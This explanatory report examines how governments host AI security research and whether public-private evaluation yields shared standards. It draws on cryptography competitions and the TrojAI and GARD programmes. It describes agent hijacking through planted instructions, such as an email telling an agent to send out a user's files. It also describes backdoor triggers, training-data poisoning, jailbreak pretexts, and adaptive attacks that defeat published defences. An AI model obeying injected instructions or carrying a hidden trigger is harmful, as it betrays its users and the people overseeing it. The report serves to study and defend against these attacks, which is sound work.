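# Governments as Hosts of AI Security Research: Can Public-Private Evaluation Produce Shared Standards?

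## What does it mean for a government to convene AI security research?

AI security research is the study of how attackers can subvert AI systems and how developers can stop them. Companies and universities do much of it on their own. Since 2023, though, the United States, the United Kingdom and other countries have founded public bodies that bring AI companies, academics and security firms together to attack AI models under agreed rules. Specialists call this red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The hope is that people who test together will adopt the same methods, and that shared standards will follow.

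No single party has everything that AI security research needs. A handful of companies hold the frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Universities and independent researchers hold much of the expertise in attacking them. Researchers at ETH Zurich, for instance, built AgentDojo, an open framework for testing AI agents that US government testers later adopted. Governments hold threat intelligence, some of it classified. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts, explains why older partnerships are a poor guide for this work. In those partnerships, the government was usually the main developer of the technology and could build security into it from the start. Private labs control frontier AI, and they see little of the classified intelligence about who is trying to steal or sabotage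 it.

None of them can set a test that all the others trust, either. A company knows its own model best, but it also has to sell it. Outside researchers need the company's cooperation because developers decide who gets access and in what form, and people who probe models without that cooperation risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Those who are let in usually have limited access, technical information and time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that the company controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator or pays one, and that payment adds a conflict of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators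 in their labs with privileges like those of employees; the same paper counts the "embedded" model among the early signs of industry capture. A government could write a test by itself, but it would need the companies' models to run it, and foreign developers would have reason to doubt its motives.

### Three kinds of attack

Agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection, is an attack on AI agents, which are programs that use a model to read email, browse the web or run code for a user. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, an email in the user's inbox might tell the agent to forward the user's files to a stranger. The attack works because the model receives its developer's instructions and the outside material as one stream of input, with no firm boundary between them.

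A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in a model during training. A model that screens security alerts might classify them correctly until one contains the trigger, then mark that one as harmless. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) demonstrates a failure of this type. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of planted documents an attacker needs barely grows with the size of the model, so a huge training set does little to dilute the poison.

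In jailbreaking, the attacker is the user, who tries to get past a model's safeguards. For example, if a chatbot refuses to give instructions for making a dangerous substance, the user might ask again and claim to need them for a spy novel.

These attacks require different kinds of access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts them partly by what the attacker controls. A jailbreaker only needs to send the model messages. A hijacker must control some outside resource that the model reads, and someone planting a backdoor must be able to alter the training data or the model itself. A convener can therefore invite the public to try jailbreaks and hijackings over the internet, but research on backdoors requires someone to train compromised models deliberately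 and distribute them for inspection.

### What an attack success rate measures

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. It depends as much on who attacks, how often, and what counts as success as it does on the model.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, describes a January 2025 experiment on an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at the time one of the more resistant models. The testers used AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a chat system and a bank. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task from its user and comes across data containing a malicious one. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI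 and its British counterpart, UK AISI, then wrote new attacks for this particular model, developing them on one random set of user tasks and scoring them on another set that they had held back. Against the same model, the success rate rose to 81%.

Repeated attempts also raise the success rate. On a selection of five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If each attempt independently had a 57% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 25 would be practically 100%. The measured rate was well below that, so the failures probably cluster in cases that the model resists nearly every time. The average doesn't show this clustering or how much the tasks differed in severity. One task was to send a harmless email to an untrusted recipient, while another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom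 note.

The 81% came from adaptive attacks, which attackers design for the particular defence under test instead of taking from a fixed list. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero. The attackers had generous computing budgets, so the results show that the defences can fail but are a less reliable guide to how often they would fail in everyday use. Still, a near-zero success rate for old attacks is weak evidence that a defence is secure.

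A fixed test loses its value for the same reason. Once defenders have seen the attacks, they can block them or train the model to resist them, and the score improves while new attacks get through as before. This can happen without any intent to cheat. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on evaluation data, and training on it is enough to spoil it for later use. This is a problem for a shared standard, which has to be open for many organisations to use it, because a set of attacks stays useful only while defenders haven't seen it.

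### Five jobs for a convener

A convener, or host, brings the parties together, sets the rules of the work and decides who sees the results. It convenes public-private evaluation, meaning testing to which a government body and private companies both contribute models, attackers, data or judgement. "Hosting" covers at least five separate jobs, and a government can take on one without the rest.

A government can fund the research through grants, contracts or prizes. It can provide the computers and the target systems for testing. The British government did so for the poisoning study above, whose researchers used Isambard-AI, a publicly supported supercomputer at the University of Bristol. A government can also decide whether an attack worked and how to score it, hold the data afterwards, and write the standard, or at least the first draft.

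Different bodies often divide these jobs. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes an agent-hijacking contest run by Gray Swan, a private security company. CAISI contributed to the method of analysis. Gray Swan released the scenarios and the judging system with a small sample of attacks, and gave each lab the attacks on its own model and on openly available ones. Only CAISI and UK AISI received the full set. Gray Swan withholds part of the data from the labs so that the test stays useful, and plans to refresh it every quarter. A government body is a plausible custodian for such data because it has no model of its own to train.

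A government body invites the most suspicion when it both evaluates AI systems and writes the standard for judging them. Even in good faith, it can write its own testing habits into the standard, leaving no outsider to notice what those tests miss. National interest makes this problem worse. CAISI's official duties include assessing both American and "adversary" systems, helping industry develop voluntary standards, and working for US dominance of international standards. A Chinese developer that received a poor mark from CAISI could fairly ask which of those duties led to that result.

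There is a decent argument for having the people who run tests also draft the standards, because they know which measurements are feasible. In their agenda, Gekker and colleagues want standards to contain things an auditor can measure, such as how fast a monitoring system detects an attack and how often it raises a false alarm. Giving the drafting to private experts doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Three of the agenda's twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, and they disclose that it could profit if others adopt their recommendations. Publishing the test method, as CAISI did with its improvements to AgentDojo, helps more than changing who drafts the standards, because sceptics can then rerun the test.

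### Four things called a standard

People who call for "standards" in AI security may have any of four things in mind.

The most modest kind of shared standard is a vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues published one in 2025, and their collaboration is a small example of convening. The group includes staff of NIST and of the US and British institutes, an academic from Northeastern University and an author from the technology company Cisco. A shared vocabulary is needed because "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from hackers or the effect of AI on national security, and people in the same meeting may use it both ways. But companies can easily accept a glossary, since it sets no test that their products could fail.

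A shared test method is harder to produce because it has to specify the target, the attackers, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, and each choice can change the result substantially. Vassilev and colleagues describe research results in this field as "routinely incomparable" because their assumptions and methods differ. One working example of a shared method is NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, public code that extends the Zurich framework and connects it to Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software, so that any laboratory can run the same hijacking tests.

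The next kind of standard is a list of security measures, such as encrypting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), restricting who can access them, and limiting what an agent may do without asking. Each measure costs money, and companies will want proof that it works, which requires a credible test method. The hardest standard to set is a pass mark, a score that a system must reach before anyone sells or buys it. A pass mark requires both an agreed test and a decision about how much risk is acceptable, and some companies will gain from it while others lose. Vassilev and colleagues expressly decline to recommend any level of acceptable risk because, they say, it depends too much on the setting.

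Committees can agree on a list of measures before any good test exists if they keep the wording loose enough. Nobody would object to a requirement to protect model weights "adequately", but it would give an auditor very little guidance.

Any of the four can take the form of a voluntary consensus standard. A committee open to companies, researchers, officials and users drafts the text, works through objections, and publishes it once there is general agreement, which need not be unanimous. Firms don't have to adopt the standard, but they do so because customers ask for it or because it saves them from writing their own. In regulation, by contrast, a public authority sets a legal requirement and can punish those who ignore it. NIST's guidance is voluntary, and the taxonomy includes a note that it creates no legal requirement or legal defence.

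In practice the two depend on each other, since lawmakers often set a general duty and leave the detail to standards. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. It doesn't explain what that means in practice, so *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes a scale of access levels. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also finds little consensus on how outside assessors should work, what they should cover, or what should happen to their results.

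### The three main public bodies

NIST is the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards body. It has no general power to regulate, and its influence rests on the quality of its technical work and its ability to bring people together. In AI, it does this partly through a consortium that began in 2024 with more than 200 organisations. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that the consortium dropped "Safety Institute" from its name in May 2026 and now has six task groups. One of them works on a "zero draft" for AI testing, an early text intended as a starting point for a standards committee.

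CAISI, part of NIST, began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made it industry's main point of contact in government for testing, with the job of signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. In autumn 2026, amid the wider rebranding of AI that TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* covers, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the older abbreviation remains more familiar. The duties listed on NIST's page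 *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those of 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Much of the centre's work begins with requests for information. In January 2026, MeriTalk reported, it invited companies to explain how they measure and improve the security of AI agents, citing concerns that included hijacking and backdoors.

UK AISI grew out of a British government taskforce that started in April 2023 with £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the Bletchley Park AI summit. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when ministers narrowed its focus to matters such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Since July 2026 it has belonged to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Its job is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It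 tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot block a release.

### The arrangements so far

Governments have tried six ways of doing this work:

- Open competitions, in which anyone may submit a design and anyone may attack it, as NIST has long done for cryptography.
- Funded research programmes, in which an agency pays teams to develop attacks and defences and then tests what they deliver.
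- Public attack contests, in which volunteers compete to break companies' models and government staff help with the judging.
- Testing agreements, under which developers let CAISI or UK AISI examine models before release.
- Joint exercises, in which testers in several countries run the same tests and compare results.
- Classified assessment of AI models' hacking ability by US security agencies, which began with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 and has come with a retreat from public reporting at CAISI.

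## What did earlier government-run competitions achieve?

The best precedent for a government host producing a shared standard comes from cryptography. Between 1997 and 2001, NIST ran an open competition to replace the cipher that American agencies and banks used to encrypt data, and most of the world now uses the winner.

### The Advanced Encryption Standard

NIST's *Strengthening Cryptographic Standards and Validation* dates the old cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), to the early 1970s, when the agency was still the National Bureau of Standards. IBM supplied the design, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, advised on it in private. The key was only 56 bits long, and critics suspected that the NSA wanted it short enough to break. By 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, had built a machine for under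 $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days.

NIST chose the replacement in public from the start. It announced the plan in January 1997, held a workshop on draft criteria in April, and published the final call in September. Entries had to encrypt data in 128-bit blocks, accept keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, and be free for anyone in the world to use. NIST said it would weigh security first, then speed and memory use on everything from smart cards to servers, then flexibility and simplicity. Each team had to submit a full specification, working code and an account of its design choices. Because NIST published the criteria before it received the entries, it could not easily tailor them to a favourite.

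NIST received 21 entries to its Advanced Encryption Standard competition by June 1998 and accepted 15 as complete, with designers from a dozen countries. At the first conference, held in California that August, cryptographers in the audience worked out an attack on Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, before the meeting ended. Rival teams soon published weaknesses in LOKI97, FROG and DEAL too. NIST did not pay for these attacks. Every team wanted to win, and breaking a competitor's cipher also made a good research paper.

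After a second conference, in Rome, NIST cut the field to five candidates in August 1999. Nobody had a practical attack on any of them, so the debate shifted to safety margins, speed and simplicity. NIST collected opinions at a third conference, in New York in April 2000. Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, got 86 votes in favour and 10 against, while IBM's MARS got 13 in favour and 84 against. The NSA told NIST that all five were secure enough for unclassified government data and left the choice to NIST. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael and published its reasons at length. After comments on the draft, it issued the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001. The American agency's choice of a Belgian design over an American company's did much to persuade foreigners that the contest was fair.

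The law required federal agencies to use NIST-approved encryption for sensitive data, which gave suppliers a reason to build AES into their products. In 2003 the NSA also approved it for classified information. AES later spread to Wi-Fi equipment, web browsers and eventually processors.

The cipher has also remained strong. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model made the best attack of its kind 200 to 800 times faster on a weakened AES, which has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. Even so, the victim would first have to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, which is far beyond any computer.

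### Later competitions and the entries that broke

NIST has used much the same procedure since.

| Competition | Formal call | Entries accepted | Later rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES (encryption) | 1997 | 15 | 5 | Standard in 2001 |
| SHA-3 (hash functions) | 2007 | 51 | 14, then 5 | Winner in 2012, standard in 2015 |
| Post-quantum cryptography | 2016 | 69 | 26, then 15 | Four algorithms chosen in 2022, three standards in 2024 |
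| Additional post-quantum signatures | 2022 | 40 | 14, then 9 | Still running |

A hash function computes a short fingerprint of a file, which software uses to check that nobody has altered the file. NIST started the SHA-3 competition after Chinese cryptographers found serious weaknesses in older hash functions, because it feared that its current family, SHA-2, would also prove weak. The competition produced a sound design, Keccak, but SHA-2 remained secure, so most software had no pressing reason to switch.

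Post-quantum cryptography is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if built, could break most of the public-key systems that now protect the internet. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* lists six conferences on the subject between 2018 and 2025. NIST released the first three standards in August 2024. FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* reports that they had changed little from the previous year's drafts.

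Two prominent candidates did not get that far. Rainbow, a signature scheme, was a finalist when Ward Beullens of IBM showed in February 2022 that a laptop could recover a key for its smallest version in a weekend. SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on secret keys, advanced to NIST's fourth round on 5 July 2022. Before the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that ran in about an hour. It used a 1997 theorem that cryptographers had overlooked.

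These failures embarrassed the designers, but they are good evidence that the procedure works, since NIST had standardised neither scheme. They are less reassuring about its speed, because both schemes had been open to attack for more than four years before the flaws were found.

### When AI joined the attackers

NIST kept nine schemes, including HAWK, in its follow-up competition in May 2026, according to its *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). According to a passage quoted in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), NIST picked HAWK for its strong performance and because it needs only whole-number arithmetic, and encouraged further analysis of its security. NIST had already asked for attacks on all the candidates in December 2025, in a message that Liu (2025) posted to its public forum.

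In July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 of computing at list prices. The person supervising it was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) explains that the model built on earlier work by Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, who had proved that finding a certain hidden symmetry would make HAWK easier to break. The model found such a symmetry. This cut the estimated work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version that the designers provided as a target, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. For HAWK-512, a version meant for real use, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still impractical. The designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but small, fast signatures were the main reason to want HAWK.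 Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm* reports that they withdrew it.

This was a fairly pure example of public-private evaluation. A government host published the target and the rules, a company supplied the attacker, and the company told the designers about the result a month before posting it to NIST's mailing list. Two rounds of expert review had missed the flaw, so surviving human attack is weaker evidence of security than it used to be. NIST may need to consider how much AI-assisted attack a candidate has survived, as well as how many years it has lasted.

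Checking attacks is becoming slower than finding them. The HAWK attack was easy to confirm because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a working key. The model found the attack on weakened AES in a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was right, because nobody can run it.

On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers, on the mathematics behind two of the finished standards. ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems in quasi-polynomial time. Its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. It is therefore faster than an exponential-time algorithm once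 problems are large enough, and the question was whether the standards use problems that large.

On present evidence, the new method does not undermine NIST's post-quantum standards. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports the findings of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 independent cryptographers who had seen the papers in advance. The panel found that, at the sizes NIST chose, the method would require far more computing resources than the best older attacks, which are already impractical. On 3 December NIST said it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in the standards, and it urged organisations to adopt them faster. It also plans to publish an earlier timetable for retiring the older algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

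NIST's confidence fits the panel's finding about today's attack, but it may not hold for later versions. The panel expects the attack to improve, and Anthropic said that the work had lowered its own long-term confidence in the two standards, as iTnews' *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption* reports. (The undisclosed weaknesses that AI companies reported to the US government around the same time concern other cryptography, already in use.) NIST's decision not to rely on lattices alone offers better protection. One of its 2024 signature standards, SLH-DSA, uses hash functions, and in March 2025 it chose HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. The panel wants NIST to go further and prioritise standardising more varied designs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid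 Anthropic Rumors*.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST has also issued a standard without a competition, and almost nobody outside the government trusted it. In 2006, NIST approved four methods of generating random numbers, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. Computers make secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can reconstruct the keys, however good the cipher.

The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step it multiplies its secret state by Q to make its output and by P to make its next state. Anyone who knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q can multiply one output by *d* to get the next secret state, and from that compute every later output. (The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.) Finding *d* from P and Q alone is infeasible, but whoever chooses the points can easily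 pick *d* first and compute them from it. The NSA never showed how it had picked P and Q.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out in 2007 that Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a NIST standard, could have a back door. NIST kept the generator and added an optional workaround, as Pacific Standard's *Government Standards Agency 'Strongly' Suggests Dropping Its Own Encryption Standard* recounts. In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had tampered with the standard. NIST then reopened its review and "strongly" advised against using the generator, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013). In its *Cryptographic Standards Statement* the agency said that it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard". That may well be true, but it hardly helped, because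 the charge was that someone else had weakened the standard and that NIST had been unable or unwilling to stop it.

The damage spread to sound work. That same autumn, NIST was proposing to trade some of Keccak's security margin for speed in the final SHA-3 standard. Respectable technical arguments supported the change, and Keccak's designers defended it. But many cryptographers now assumed the change was meant to weaken the standard, and NIST dropped it. As late as 2018, an international standards committee rejected two small ciphers designed by the NSA, and some of the objecting delegates had cited Dual_EC_DRBG.

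NIST's director asked an outside advisory committee to investigate. Its July 2014 report called for more in-house cryptographers and more explicit rules on openness. According to NIST, the committee accepted that NIST could keep seeking the NSA's advice, as long as it could judge that advice for itself and reject it. A host without its own experts has to take a powerful partner's word, and this problem could recur now that the NSA has a part in AI testing.

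### Contests with hidden data

An AES-style contest is held to find one design that everybody can adopt. NIST also runs measurement contests, which don't need a winner. In these, NIST keeps the answers or the test data hidden, scores all entrants the same way, and repeats the exercise for years.

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST started in 1992 with the Defense Department's research agency, compared search engines on the same data. NIST gave every team a large collection of documents and a set of topics, and each team returned a ranked list of documents for each topic. Nobody could check every document for every topic, so NIST pooled the highest-ranked documents from all the teams and had human assessors mark which were relevant. Participants agreed not to use the results in advertising, which made a bad score easier to accept.

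Over the first six years or so, the effectiveness of the systems roughly doubled. Each year's topics were different, so easier questions could explain part of the gain. To check, researchers at Cornell University ran successive versions of their own search system on the same test sets, and the newer versions did much better. Progress on the old collections then became harder to see. In 2009 Timothy Armstrong and colleagues at the University of Melbourne reviewed a decade of papers claiming gains on those collections and found no upward trend, largely because researchers kept comparing their systems with weak ones.

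TREC's test method became a shared standard without needing a committee vote. Researchers around the world adopted its pooling technique, scoring software and test collections, and Japanese and European groups set up similar contests.

NIST's face recognition tests hide the data more thoroughly. Developers submit compiled software, and NIST runs it on its own computers against photographs the developers never see. In 1993, when the Defense Department ran the tests, leading software missed 79% of true matches when set to accept one impostor in a thousand. By 2006 it missed about 1% at the same setting, though the photographs had improved too. In searches of a large database of police photographs, the best software failed to find the right person 4% of the time in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. Since 2017 developers have been able to submit new versions at any time of year.

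A neutral tester can also measure weaknesses that vendors would rather not publicize. In 2019 NIST compared error rates across demographic groups and found that many algorithms falsely matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. NIST publishes the scores from these tests without setting a pass mark, so government buyers and others decide what is good enough.

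In July 2026 NIST announced a successor for general AI models, the AI Technology Evaluation. Data providers contribute a private dataset and a task, and model providers submit models to attempt the task. NIST offers itself as a "neutral 3rd party" in the road map it published with the launch, and it promises a public leaderboard with measures of uncertainty. It hopes to reach hundreds of tasks eventually.

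AITE is very small so far. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three tests, all on images: reading measurements from quantum devices (641 trials), checking genetic variants (10,000) and spotting public-safety emergencies (3,000). The only model listed is an unnamed example from 2025. None of the tests involves an attacker, and NIST's *FAQs* warn against assuming that a model will do equally well on new tasks. The arrangement could still be useful for AI security, because hidden attacks remain effective as tests for longer than published ones. Another NIST programme, GenAI, may be a closer parallel to AI security testing. It scores some entrants on generating synthetic material and others on detecting it, so the test gets harder as the generators improve.

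### Would the same methods work for AI models?

Cryptographers can say in a sentence what a cipher should do: without the key, no attack should work better than trying every key. Given that standard, even an impractical attack needing 2¹⁰⁵ messages counts as a result, because it shows exactly how much of the safety margin is gone.

No single sentence defines security for an AI model. An agent that emails a file to a stranger may be obeying its user or a hijacker, and the action looks the same either way. Whether a chemistry answer is dangerous depends on who asked and what they already know. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft guide to AI testing, acknowledges that requirements and test methods can vary a great deal with the use. A host can avoid this problem by testing something narrower, such as AgentDojo's hijacking scenarios, where two laboratories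 can agree on whether an attack worked. But the result then applies only to those scenarios, and it would be a mistake to call the winner "secure".

Time is also a problem. AES took almost five years from announcement to standard, and the first post-quantum standards took about eight. The entries barely changed during those years, so an attack published one year still mattered the next. AI developers release new models every few months and may alter the safeguards around them more often than that. By the end of a five-year contest between models, nobody would still be using the winner. One answer, suggested by the face recognition tests, is to standardise the test and let the products change. That works if the hidden data stays representative. Photographs mostly do, but attacks soon become outdated because attackers adapt, so NIST would have to keep recruiting people to write new ones.

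Access may be harder to solve. Anyone could download an AES candidate and attack it for years without asking permission, because a good cipher stays safe when everything except the key is public. With most frontier models, the company decides who may attack them and how. Most face recognition vendors were willing to hand over software because a good ranking helped them sell it. Amazon, a notable exception, did not submit its Rekognition system to the 2019 study, and said that customers used it as a cloud service that nobody could download and test elsewhere. Most frontier models are also cloud services. NIST could ask for the weights, which few companies would want to give it, or it could send its hidden questions to the company's servers, where the company might be able to record them. Openly downloadable models avoid this problem, but a contest limited to them would exclude many of the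 systems that people most want tested.

The most serious difference, though, is that a cipher competition needs some entries to withstand attack. NIST could reject the broken entries in 1999 because five good ones remained. Most of the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked would also have been rejected, so if NIST held such a contest today, it might have nothing to standardise. It could still rank the entries by how much effort it took to break them, which would be useful to buyers but would fall far short of a standard like AES.

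A competition would have a better chance with a smaller target that stays the same when the model changes. One candidate is the software around an agent that decides which actions it may take after reading untrusted material. Its designers could publish the rules and the code, rival teams could attack it on any model they liked, and everyone could see when an attack succeeded. Attackers would have a fixed target, as they did with the AES candidates, although this wouldn't make the model itself trustworthy.

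## What have governments gained by funding attack and defence research?

In the AES competition, rival designers tried to break each other's candidates for free, so NIST did not have to pay anyone to do it. AI security has few designs good enough for such a contest. Governments have therefore paid universities and companies to build attacks or defences, then tested them on a common test bed.

### TrojAI and the search for backdoors

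The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced its TrojAI programme in 2019 to study whether an agency can tell if someone has planted a backdoor in a model it has bought or downloaded. The agency wouldn't have the training data, so a detector would have to work from the model alone.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the work of four research teams. The chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, the contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International led the teams, with partners at Purdue, Indiana, Boston and other universities. NIST ran the test server and, with help from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia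 National Laboratories, built and analysed the tests.

To test detectors, the evaluators needed models whose backdoors they knew about, so they trained 19,264 models, about half with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with nine billion parameters. In each round NIST published some models for practice and hid the rest. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software, and NIST ran them on machines cut off from the internet. As in NIST's face recognition tests, nobody outside could inspect the hidden material by hand. The scores went on a public leaderboard, which outside researchers could also enter.

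In April 2024 NIST opened a round on language models. It made 24 test models by fine-tuning openly available ones, then published 12 and hid 12. NIST included a poisoned model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time and the model still did reasonably well on a general-knowledge exam. Detectors had to estimate the probability that each hidden model contained a backdoor. NIST scored them by the chance that they would rate a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. By 1 July four teams had perfect scores.

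Evaluators at Carnegie Mellon then ran the four winning detectors on a harder set of 12 models, which NIST had trained but left out of the round and whose backdoors worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did about as well as guessing. An attacker may still be satisfied with an unreliable backdoor, because it takes fewer poisoned samples to plant and the trigger has many chances to work in a widely used model.

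Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round, on question-answering models, the same check worsened the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. But the 2024 round also lacked the second hidden set that NIST had used in most earlier rounds to catch teams tuning their detectors to the first. The perfect scores are therefore good evidence about strong backdoors in those particular models, but about little else.

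### What TrojAI found

Two ways of finding backdoors emerged. Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical oddities. It is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has similar clean and poisoned models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from the suspected behaviour to find an input that sets it off. It needs much more computing power but did better as the models grew. Neither method transferred easily between kinds of AI, and teams had to do substantial new work to move from images to text.

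False alarms were a problem throughout. Clean models sometimes learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" Trojans. The distinction between natural and planted Trojans may not matter much to a buyer, since the model is unsafe either way, but it makes a detector's accuracy hard to define.

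Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. NIST scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (share of the model's ordinary performance kept)

If a repair cut the attack success rate from 100% to 40% and kept 90% of the model's exam score, its fidelity would be 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The best entry on the leaderboard for language models in late 2024 scored 0.52. NIST's own sample entry came third of seven with 0.45, which suggests that the specialists had made little progress.

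Some of the most useful lessons were about testing. NIST at first used a scoring rule that heavily punished confident mistakes, and teams spent much effort adjusting their stated probabilities instead of improving detection. NIST eventually changed the rule. The evaluators also found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. They could make that comparison only because every team had submitted working software to the same server.

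TrojAI's final report describes poor prospects for finding triggers in large language models, because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the course of a conversation, and there are far too many possible inputs to search. TrojAI didn't test frontier models, which are much larger than any model on its server.

### GARD and deceptive inputs

While IARPA looked for tampering done during training, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded work on attacks against finished models. Its programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), ran from 2020 to 2024. An attacker alters a deceptive input, or adversarial example, so that a model misreads it. For instance, a printed patch stuck on a wall can make a camera system report an object that isn't there.

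DARPA had good reason to want better testing of defences. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, and fully or partly broke seven. The designers of those defences had mostly tested them against attacks that were too weak. DARPA's GARD programme therefore paid some groups to build defences and others to build tools to attack them. Intel and Georgia Tech led one of the defence teams, in what Intel described as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort.

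DARPA released the evaluation tools to the public in 2021. Armory, by the contractor Two Six Technologies, runs a chosen attack against a chosen model and defence in a fixed software environment, so another laboratory can repeat the test. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM had started before GARD, is a library of ready-made attacks and defences. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, contributed APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real places. Google Research added teaching material on how to test a defence properly.

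GARD did not produce the general guarantee in its name. Researchers can prove that a model will resist certain narrow changes, such as very small alterations to an image's pixels, but an attacker can make a different kind of change. GARD's tools were the more durable result. NIST built attacks from IBM's toolbox into Dioptra, its own software for testing AI models.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to August 2025, tested how well AI could defend ordinary software. Teams built systems that find and repair flaws in source code without human help. The contest did not test the security of AI itself, and involved no poisoning, hijacking or jailbreaking of the models inside those systems. It is still useful evidence about governments as hosts, because the government built a large test bed and AI companies helped supply it.

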